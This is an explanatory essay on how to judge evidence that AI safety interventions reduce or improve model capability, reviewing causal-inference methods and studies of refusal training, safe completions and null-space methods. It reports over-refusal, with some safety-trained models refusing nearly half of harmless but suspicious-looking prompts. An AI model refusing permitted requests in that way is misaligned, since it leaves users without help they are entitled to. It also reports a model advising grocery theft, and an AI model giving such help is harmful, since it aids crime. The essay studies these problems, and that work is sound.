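# Anecdotes and controlled comparisons as evidence about AI safety interventions

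## What it takes to show that a safety intervention changed capability

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to keep those models from causing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, remove hazardous material from training data, and put filters between models and users. People disagree about how this work affects the models' usefulness. Many users and some researchers think it makes models worse at legitimate tasks, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Other researchers find little or no loss, and some companies claim a gain. People can contradict each other and all be accurate because they rely on very different kinds of evidence. One person may describe an afternoon of poor results from a coding assistant, while another quotes an average over thousands of test questions.

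### Interventions, safeguards and capability

A safety intervention is anything that people do to make an AI system safer. Six types cover most cases:

- Training: human raters score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred, including refusals to help build a bomb.
- Data filtering: the developer leaves certain virology papers out of the text the model learns from.
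- A runtime filter: a separate program, called a classifier, reads each message and blocks requests for malware.
- Restricted access: a company gives a new model to a small group of testers before the public gets it.
- An instruction: a pharmacy's chatbot runs with a standing order to pass questions about doses to a pharmacist.
- An organisational rule: a bank lets its AI agent prepare payments but requires an employee to approve each one.

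Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review most of these methods in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and note drawbacks. Content filters need extra computing power. Algorithms that make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge also remove some beneficial uses of that knowledge. Sandboxing, which stops an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world, also stops it from completing some tasks. There is therefore agreement that an intervention can have drawbacks, but disagreement about how large they are and who bears them.

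A safeguard is a safety intervention that acts while the system runs, such as the malware filter above. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any protective measure.) The narrower sense matters for evidence because an engineer can switch a running filter off and send the same request again. A change to the training data becomes part of the model, so seeing how the model would have turned out without it requires training a second one.

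The same report's glossary defines capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them "in specific conditions". The conditions matter here because adding a filter changes them, even if the model behind it stays the same. A user who needs a piece of code is as badly off when the model refuses to write it as when the model can no longer write it, though the two problems have different remedies.

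### The missing "otherwise"

Saying that an intervention helped or hurt means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, a comparison of methods for studying causes, gives the example of a driver called Alison who turns left at a fork, arrives late for work and blames the turn. The turn may be to blame, but proving it would require Alison to drive both roads at the same time. What would have happened without the supposed cause is called the counterfactual. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains that a person either receives a treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes always goes unobserved. Statisticians call this "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

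Claims about safety interventions have the same problem. A developer who writes "the filter ruined my afternoon" is claiming that the afternoon would have gone better without the filter, which the developer can't observe. A company that credits its safety training for a more reliable product is making the same kind of claim about the product without that training. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also treats many of the central decisions in building language models as questions about causes.

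Once both outcomes have a number, the definition is a subtraction:

**capability cost = score without the intervention − score with it**

If a model solves 80% of a set of tasks without a filter and 78% with it, the filter lowers the score by 2 percentage points. A negative drop means that the system did better with the filter.

Researchers calculate the capability loss from safety training in different ways. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the model's score after safety alignment from the score of the pre-trained model, which has been through only the first and broadest stage of training. If the later training also taught the model to follow instructions, the difference mixes the effects of both. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety-training method for models that reason step by step, subtracts in the same direction but counts any gain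 as zero, so its measure can't show an improvement. Applying this measure to each test and then averaging the results can also mislead. If a model gains a point on one test and loses a point on another, the average loss comes out as half a point, when it would be zero if gains were counted.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Sun and colleagues use a second comparison inside their training method, against an update that trains the model on reasoning problems alone. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model scores 70 before any further training, 73 after training on safety and reasoning together, and 75 after training on reasoning only. Safety training then shows no loss of capability against the starting score, but a loss of 2 points against the score the developer could have reached by putting the same effort into reasoning alone. Both results are correct, so a report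 that gives only one of them is of little use unless it names the comparison.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) widens the term "safety tax" further to include the complexity of implementing a technique as well as any lost capability, on the grounds that developers skip techniques that are awkward to build. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, observes that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. Anyone comparing two published "taxes" should first check that both measure the same thing.

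### What stands in for it

Since the counterfactual is usually out of reach, each kind of evidence offers a substitute.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What stands in for "otherwise" |
|---|---|---|
| Incident anecdote | An account of one event or one user's experience | The teller's belief about how things would have gone |
| Customer statistics or survey | Figures or opinions from organisations that use a product or follow a practice | Organisations that do not, or the same ones at an earlier date |
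| Production comparison | Tests of two released systems that differ in more than the intervention | The other system, with all its other differences |
| A/B test | A live experiment that assigns users or sessions at random to two versions | The users or sessions that chance gave the other version |
| Ablation | A test, repeated after removing or swapping one component | The same system without that component, on the same tasks |

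An A/B test is a much better substitute for observing the same user on both versions. As Bulbulia explains, random assignment recovers the average outcome for each version because chance spreads every other relevant factor, such as skill, patience, and difficulty of the work, evenly across the two groups. It cannot show what a particular user would have experienced on the other version. The averages are reliable only if the groups are large enough to rule out chance imbalances and people stay with the version they were assigned.

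*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant suited to language models. Two models each answer the same prompt, the system shows the user one answer, chosen at random, and the user rates it without seeing the other. The researcher keeps both answers, including the unrated one.

An ablation, which compares a system with the same system minus one component, comes even closer to showing what would have happened without the intervention. Software has no memory of a previous test unless someone gives it one, so a researcher can run the same case twice. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this property in a study where a model plays survey respondents. The researchers can put the same simulated person under every condition, which no survey of real people allows. However, a language model can answer the same prompt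 differently from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs proves little. An ablation also isolates a component's effect only if removing the component changes nothing else. Removing a filter leaves the model untouched, but removing the effect of safety training requires a retrained model or an edited copy, and either can differ from the original in unintended ways.

### Four questions to ask of a study

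*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts to AI a scheme that the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell published in 2002. The guidelines address trials with human participants, but the questions behind them suit any comparison:

1. Does the study measure the right thing?
2. Did the intervention, and nothing else, cause the difference?
3. Is the sample large enough?
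4. Does the result carry over to other settings?

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a flawless experiment with a badly chosen outcome gives what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question".

The measured effect of a safety intervention depends a good deal on the test questions. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, point out that ordinary harmless tasks rarely set off a model's safety behaviour, so a test made up of such tasks can show almost no loss of helpfulness, however large the loss is on borderline requests. They therefore used harmless requests that look sensitive (asking how to kill a stuck computer process would be one) and compared four models with copies whose refusal behaviour they had disabled. Another AI model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. On two of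 their three sets of requests, extra refusals accounted for much less than the whole loss. Much of the rest came from answers that complied but gave fewer usable steps and covered less, which a study that only counted refusals would have missed. However, a test made up entirely of borderline requests overstates the loss for someone who seldom makes them.

The usual obstacle to showing cause is a confounder, which is another difference between the groups that could explain the result. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives a medical example in which doctors give one treatment mainly to patients they expect to recover, and the analyst doesn't know this. That treatment would look better even if the two treatments were identical. Yoon and colleagues also faced a confounder. A model may serve users worse in Thai than in English because of safety training, or because it is weak in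 Thai anyway. Comparing each model with its own unaligned copy in each language removes most of the effect of that weakness.

A selection effect is a difference that arises because the cases observed, or the organisations that adopted something, were atypical to begin with. Early adopters of an AI tool tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other users, so their results make the tool look better than it is. Selection can also affect benchmark scores. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that alignment training raised refusals without lowering the accuracy of the answers the models still gave. On sensitive questions, accuracy rose from about 0.48 for base models to about 0.66 for instruction-tuned ones. The paper interprets this as models withholding knowledge rather than losing it, which is plausible. But the questions a model still answers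 are a selected set, and if it declines the ones it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises with no change in what it knows. Scoring both versions of a model on only the questions that both answered would test for this.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Suppose a test estimates that a filter lowers a model's score by half a point, with an interval running from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 2.5. The loss is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a loss that many customers would mind. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The guidelines warn that small studies miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they do detect, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical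 significance.

Whether a result carries over depends on the model version, the tasks and the people. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training generally reduced performance more for users of other languages than for users of English, so a result from English prompts is weak evidence of the effect on Korean-speaking customers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that an average effect close to zero can coexist with large effects, good or bad, in some subgroups.

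### A worked example

A hypothetical company has two models. The strong model solves 80% of users' tasks, and the weak model solves 60%. To make misuse harder, the company adds a safeguard that flags tasks resembling cyberattacks and sends them to the weak model. Real products have used this arrangement too. We assume for now that flagged tasks are as hard as any others. Each flagged task is then 20 percentage points less likely to be solved, so the success rate for any group of users falls by 20 points multiplied by the share of their tasks that the safeguard flags.

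If the safeguard flags 1% of all tasks, the company's overall success rate drops from 80% to 79.8%, a loss of 0.2 points. But if a security engineer's legitimate daily work looks like hacking and the safeguard flags 40% of it, the engineer's success rate drops from 80% to 72%, a loss of 8 points. That means 28 failures per hundred tasks instead of 20. The engineer is right to complain that the product has become noticeably worse, and the company is also right to reply that the average effect is negligible. The same lost tasks can account for both losses. If engineers like this one send 2.5% of all traffic and nobody else triggers the safeguard, their 8-point loss averages out to 0.2 points across all traffic.

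The engineer can be less sure that the safeguard caused any particular failure. Of the 40 rerouted tasks, the weak model fails 16. The strong model would have failed 8 of the 40, and if it can solve everything the weak one can, those 8 are among the 16. An engineer who blames the safeguard for every failed rerouted task is therefore wrong half the time, and can tell which half only by rerunning the failed tasks on the strong model.

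The company's figure also has weaknesses. A benchmark with no security tasks would show no loss, and a live test too small to detect a change of 0.2 points would probably find no significant difference. The assumption about difficulty may also be wrong. If the weak model solves only 30% of security tasks while the strong one still solves 80%, the gap on flagged work is 50 points instead of 20. The average loss then rises to half a point, which still looks harmless, but the engineer's loss rises to 20 points.

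## The case that safety interventions reduce capability

A language model stores everything it has learned in one large set of numbers, called weights, and a single weight can contribute to many skills. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error on the current examples. When those examples consist of harmful requests and refusals, an update that makes refusals more likely can also disturb weights that algebra or translation depends on. People who think safety training reduces capability usually have some version of this argument in mind, and researchers can test it. If it is right, skills that the safety examples leave out should get worse, the decline should grow as training continues, and including examples of the old skills in the training should prevent much of it.

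### OpenAI's regressions in 2022

Some of the best-known early measurements came from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards outputs that the second model rated highly.

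The contractors preferred the finished model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On several public tests, though, reinforcement learning on its own had made the model worse. These scores are for the largest version, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With general text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
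| DROP (reasoning about figures in a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French–English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy, which was to train the model on eight pieces of general text from GPT-3's original training data for every episode of reinforcement learning. This reversed most of the drop in scores and roughly doubled the training time. OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward when its output probabilities depart from those of an earlier model. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the scores.

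Mixing in general text restored less of the lost performance than it appears from the table. When the prompt had no solved examples, the intervention lowered the largest model's DROP score from 27.53 to 13.08, and mixing in general text raised it only to 15.23.

It is also unclear how much safety training contributed to these regressions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in their training data. When they asked the finished model how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested stealing from less busy areas of the shop and bribing an employee. The regressions mostly came from training the model to follow instructions and satisfy raters, so they are weak evidence about how much refusals reduce capability. Ouyang and colleagues did recognize that the question matters for safety, because if alignment makes a model worse at useful tasks, people have a reason to use unaligned ones.

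### Refusal training and reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much refusal training reduces the capability of large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems. That training had made the model much better at reasoning but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

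Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain includes a long chain of reasoning about the request before the refusal. They tested capability on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). They measured safety by counting how many of 1,000 unseen harmful questions the model answered harmfully.

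| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average reasoning score by 30.91 points, to below that of the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers while reducing the average reasoning score by 7.09 points. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there amounts to three questions, which account for almost half of its average loss.

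Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects differed between the two. It lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by one point (two questions out of 198) and reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by 8.08 points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But SafeChain made LIMO less capable without making it safer, which looks more like failed training than a trade-off.

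The DirectRefusal result also has a rival explanation. The dataset teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it also teaches it to think for only one short line before answering, and that habit alone would ruin its results in competition maths. Huang and colleagues didn't train a control model on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to think less.

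### Refusals or unfamiliar text?

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *Safety Tax*, followed up a related suspicion. Safety datasets usually contain text written by another model or a person. Training on this text pulls the model away from its own way of writing, and Xie and colleagues suspected that this caused much of the loss in capability.

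In this method, the model first rewrites each chain of reasoning and each answer from the safety data in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds a length limit or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text. Training then proceeds as usual.

Xie and colleagues tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts. They used three safety datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 (whose reasoning refers to written safety policies) and R1-ACT (whose reasoning follows fixed steps, including one that assesses harmfulness).

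| Safety dataset | Reasoning, ordinary data | Reasoning, refined data | Safe responses, ordinary data | Safe responses, refined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost to DirectRefusal, 21.2 of the 36.7 lost to R1-ACT, and only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost to STAR-1. Much the same lessons in different words led to smaller losses, which needs explaining if safety as such caused the original ones. However, between 9 and 16 points were still missing in every case, so unfamiliar wording is probably not the whole explanation. Rewriting can also change the length and form of the reasoning, so it is hard to say exactly what helped.

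Follow-up runs with DirectRefusal support the prediction that more training does more harm. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of ordinary examples rose from 100 to 600. Among runs with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples went from none to all. But these results are noisy. Two runs that seem to use the same recipe (600 ordinary examples) scored 16.4% and 29.0%.

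Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on ordinary DirectRefusal data, as Huang and colleagues had. Their GPQA score was almost exactly the same, but their MATH500 score was 74.4, compared with 48.8 in the earlier work. Both teams found a large loss, but the size of the loss on MATH500 may depend a good deal on how a team runs and grades the test.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may be over-refusal. The trained models' responses to maths problems shared few words with the original model's, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the trained models' repeated use of stock refusal phrases. A model that refuses to solve an equation scores zero on it even if it can still do the maths. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 100% to 49.8% after training on DirectRefusal.

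After only ten DirectRefusal examples, the model responded safely to 89.3% of harmful prompts but already refused about half of the harmless ones. Most of the safety gain and most of the over-refusal therefore came long before the thousandth example, while maths accuracy kept falling as the examples accumulated.

### The training objective matters too

The cost may also depend on the training objective, the formula that defines what counts as an error. In January 2026 researchers approached this from the opposite direction. They fine-tuned models on harmless data and measured what happened to both capability and safety. They held the data, subject area, architecture and optimisation fixed and varied only the objective, of which they tried six:

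- supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers
- DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- ORPO, which imitates the better answer and penalises the worse one
- fine-tuning with a KL penalty
- conditional fine-tuning
- inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked

With a small training budget, the six objectives left models about equally resistant to adversarial prompts, although capability differed. With larger budgets, the objectives' results diverged sharply. Under supervised and preference-based tuning, gains in capability came with greater vulnerability to attack and persona drift. ORPO and the KL penalty reduced both problems substantially.

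This supports the core of the position, because there was a tradeoff between capability and safety in a controlled comparison. It also counts against the strongest version, because the size of the tradeoff depended on the objective. The experiment measured how much safety was lost when capability was added, so it doesn't show how much capability a safety intervention removes. The two effects can differ. For example, a KL penalty protected safety here, but it had failed to restore OpenAI's test scores in 2022.

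### A geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical reason why a safety intervention could greatly reduce one capability and leave another unchanged. While a model processes text, each layer holds a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in a particular direction makes the model's behaviour safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest, and these directions together span what Young calls the capability subspace.

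Take the safety direction as an arrow of length 1 and project it onto the capability subspace, as a lamp projects a shadow onto a floor. The tax rate is the squared length of that shadow. For a single capability, it depends only on the angle between the two directions:

**tax rate = (cosine of the angle)²**

At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25. At 90 degrees both are zero, and training can improve safety without affecting the skill. As the angle shrinks towards zero, the rate approaches 1.

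Young also derives how much safety a developer can gain while leaving every capability unchanged. If training may move the model's internal state by at most a distance B, the largest such gain is B × √(1 − tax rate). At a tax rate of 0.25, this is about 0.87 × B, so a developer who accepts no capability loss gives up only 13% of the achievable safety gain.

Squaring removes the sign from the tax rate. A capability's direction is the one in which its score rises, so at 60 degrees a step towards safety also improves the skill, while at 120 degrees the same step worsens it by the same amount. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. It therefore measures how entangled safety is with a skill, but predicting a loss also requires the sign. Young does allow for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability helps to achieve safety, but the rate alone can't identify such cases.

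Young then splits the tax into two parts. One part arises because a model has more concepts than dimensions and has to store unrelated ones at angles that are not quite 90 degrees. This part shrinks as models get wider, provided the number of unrelated skills grows more slowly than the width. The other part comes from real overlap between tasks, and scale does not remove it. Young's examples include persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry. The tax on arithmetic and translation should belong to the part that shrinks.

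The theory assumes that models encode concepts as directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds only for small changes, since a large change can rotate the directions. Young shows that several earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them too.

In a proper test, researchers would start before any safety training by using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to measure the safety direction and the directions for a range of tasks. They would rank the tasks by predicted performance loss, then apply the safety training and compare the ranking with the actual losses. Repeating this on a family of models of increasing width would show whether the performance loss shrinks for translation but persists for chemistry.

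OpenAI's figures from 2022 are a rough first test of the second prediction, and they are not encouraging. Before the remedy was applied, reinforcement learning lowered translation scores by 9.7 points on the smallest model, 5.5 on the middle one and 13.4 on the largest. These results don't refute the theory, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure angles, and the largest model may have moved further from its starting point.

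### Methods that report little or no loss

If there is room for free safety gains, a training method could aim for it deliberately. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do roughly that. They feed 1,000 ordinary samples of common-sense, maths and coding material through the model and record the inputs that reach each block of weights. Call the block W, the recorded inputs K, and the change that safety training would make Δ. After the change, the block's output for those inputs is

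**(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK**

If ΔK is zero, the output is the same as before. The method therefore removes the components of each safety update that would make ΔK nonzero. The samples use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues protect only the directions used above a set threshold, which makes the guarantee approximate.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, from 41.88% to 19.54%, and none of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score for following instructions fell slightly, from 96.15 to 93.23, and the other six scores changed by less than a point. Results for rival methods varied widely under the same tests. SafeRLHF lowered the Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark from 74.80 to 44.63, while BFPO, which mixes general data with the safety data, caused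 little loss.

In an ablation by Niu and colleagues, reinforcement learning without any constraint made the models safe but damaged their general capabilities. Adding a KL penalty preserved the capabilities but lost much of the safety. The null-space constraint came close to keeping both, but raising the number of protected samples from 500 to 2,000 still improved capability and reduced safety.

Both models had already been through their makers' safety training, so the method had less to change. The Llama model started with an attack success rate below 8% on six of the seven safety benchmarks, whereas s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60% of the questions.

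SAVeR², the method of Sun and colleagues, starts from reasoning models with weaker safeguards, which makes the task harder. It trains on reasoning problems and harmful requests together. At each step, it compares the update that would help reasoning with the one that would help safety. Where they conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update.

The average score on five capability tests rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, a general-knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The protective steps seem to matter, because leaving out either the reasoning data or the correction lowered the 7-billion model's score on a maths test by about 2.5 points.

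Some losses don't show in the averages. The same 7-billion-parameter model dropped six points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and gains on the other tests made up for less than half of that. Over-refusal is a bigger problem. The original model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts that look suspicious. SAVeR² raised this to 47.67%, or to 22.33% with extra training against over-refusal. The safety scores reported with the 7-billion-parameter model's capability results match the version without the extra training, so the model with almost no capability loss appears to be the one that refused nearly half of these prompts.

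A smaller experiment by Xie and colleagues may be the most awkward result for this position. They froze the weights of s1.1-7B and used refined DirectRefusal data to train a small add-on. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose from 57.8 to 59.2. The matching run on ordinary data left the safety rate at 38.3%. That run apparently taught the model nothing about refusing, so we can't tell from it whether the refined wording or the add-on produced the result.

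### Particular methods or safety training as such?

The evidence against particular methods is strong. Two teams have found that supervised training on a thousand templated refusals can greatly reduce a reasoning model's capability. The evidence that safety training must lower general test scores is much weaker, because Niu and colleagues' Qwen model and the model with Xie and colleagues' add-on both became far safer with no meaningful loss on the tests used.

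Those successes required someone to decide which capabilities to protect. Null-space training protects what its 1,000 samples exercise, and Niu and colleagues found that samples from a single domain preserved general capability less well than a mixture. A skill that nobody thought to include, such as drafting contracts in Polish, may not be protected, and probably no benchmark would reveal its loss. Protecting capabilities also takes work, as OpenAI's doubled training time showed. A developer who only adds refusals should still expect to lose some capability, which is probably the most useful form of the position in practice.

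Refusals of borderline requests are a separate problem, and projecting gradients away from maths does not prevent them. None of Niu and colleagues' fourteen measures counted refusals of harmless requests, so the near-zero loss they found does not cover such refusals. Developers may be able to reduce them by other means, such as safe-completion training, which rewards a safe and partly helpful answer where the model would otherwise refuse.

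The general claim is most likely to hold for skills that can also be used to cause harm. The capability tests in these studies focus on maths, coding, general knowledge and following instructions, and mostly don't cover the areas where Young expects a permanent tax. In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could add advanced chemistry to the samples that null-space training protects, then measure how much harder it becomes to teach the model to refuse requests for dangerous syntheses. If the overlap is real, adding chemistry should make this considerably harder, while adding the same amount of arithmetic should make little difference.

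## The case that safety interventions cost little or improve capability

People who think safety interventions do little harm to a model's capabilities argue that behaving well is one more skill for the model to learn. A large language model can translate French, summarise a contract and repair a computer program, and learning one of these skills does not seem to ruin the others. On this view, a model with enough capacity can learn to refuse a request for malware and keep everything else it knows. If so, the losses that researchers have measured come from small models or clumsy training, and they should shrink as models grow, because larger models learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less of what they learned before.

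The survey *EvalSafetyGap* covers studies that traced refusals to small, identifiable parts of particular models, which suggests that training can change refusals without changing much else. But finding where a model's refusals come from doesn't show that safety training changes only that part.

### Anthropic's finding on model size

The argument goes back to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and compared two replies at each step. They picked the more helpful reply when they wanted help with a task, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so that training could steer the models away from it. Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback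 (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

Bai and colleagues compared each trained model with the raw model it came from on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about level when it contained some. The team concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability".

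They also tested whether the same conversational training interfered with specialised skills by applying it to models already trained on Python code. Coding scores fell for small models and rose for large ones. The gains were modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the raw model's prompt raised its score slightly more than the training did.

The size result has two weaknesses. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may have suited large models better than small ones, because the crowdworkers had chatted with 52-billion-parameter models. The more serious weakness is that comparison with a raw model mixes the effects of learning to help and learning to refuse. A model with only the helpfulness training is a better control. Anthropic built such models, and crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred them to the models with both kinds of training. Bai and colleagues expected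 that caution "may cut into model performance on the margin".

One of their experiments does isolate harmlessness, using preference models, which predict which reply people will prefer. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models therefore handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better, at least when judging replies, though the same may not be true when writing them.

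### Later evidence on size

Few people have tested the size claim directly since then. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of what gets better or worse as models grow, cites only Anthropic's papers from 2021 and 2022 for the claim that the tax shrinks. The 10-billion-parameter threshold also has clear exceptions. OpenAI's largest model in 2022 was bigger than any of Anthropic's, and reinforcement learning still lowered its French translation score by 13 points. The reasoning model s1.1-32B lost 31 points on average after training on a thousand templated refusals. The threshold probably applies to Anthropic's method in 2022 rather than to large models in general.

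Canale's own experiment measured how much corrective training Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, needed to reach a fixed standard of behaviour. Each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had to stay within 2 points of where it started. The computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. The amount needed to correct stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, grew roughly with the square root of size, so a model 100 times larger needed about nine times as much. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the amount grew almost in proportion to size, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify.

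These results suggest that some corrections reduce capability relatively little in large models. However, the experiment capped the loss of capability in advance, so it can't show whether that loss shrinks as models grow. It also used two-choice questions, which give models no opportunity to over-refuse.

Studies of refusals and usefulness suggest that training method matters more than model size to the balance between safety and usefulness. *The Alignment Veto* defines "safety tax" as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 aligned models, its correlation with size was weak (0.17) and not statistically significant. With so few models, the rough 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.34 to 0.60), so the link could still be substantial. Within two model families, though, each further stage of alignment training added refusals. *aiXamine* (2026), which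 compares models of different sizes in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, also identifies training after the first, general stage as the main influence on this balance. Very small models, however, seemed to lack the capacity for complex safety behaviour.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some people go further and claim that alignment can make a model more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on a forum for alignment researchers, uses RLHF as its main example. RLHF makes models less toxic. It also makes them much better at tasks and conversation, which is why the leading laboratories have all adopted it. GPT-4 is both safer and far more useful than GPT-4-base, the version without this training. If more techniques worked this way, companies racing to build stronger systems would adopt them out of self-interest.

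Commenters on the essay raised three objections:

- Raters in RLHF usually reward helpfulness and decency together. If a company told them to reward helpfulness alone, one commenter expected the model to become more capable still.
- A company might have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else, in which case alignment still has a cost.
- Alignment research could make today's AI more useful on average, while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than the dangerous kind.

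The essay's defenders replied that RLHF accounts for much more of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version than refusals do. That is true, but it supports the objection about raters. Most of what RLHF adds is helpfulness, so comparing a finished assistant with a raw model shows that the training as a whole is worthwhile. It doesn't show that the safety part avoids a net loss in performance, and Anthropic's helpful-only models suggest that it caused a small one. Testing whether safety training improves capability requires a control that already has the helpfulness training. Two OpenAI studies come closer to having such a control.

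### Safe completions instead of refusals

OpenAI trained earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this approach can be brittle. The model o3 answered in full when they asked in neutral technical language how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

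Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the question. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward is the product:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

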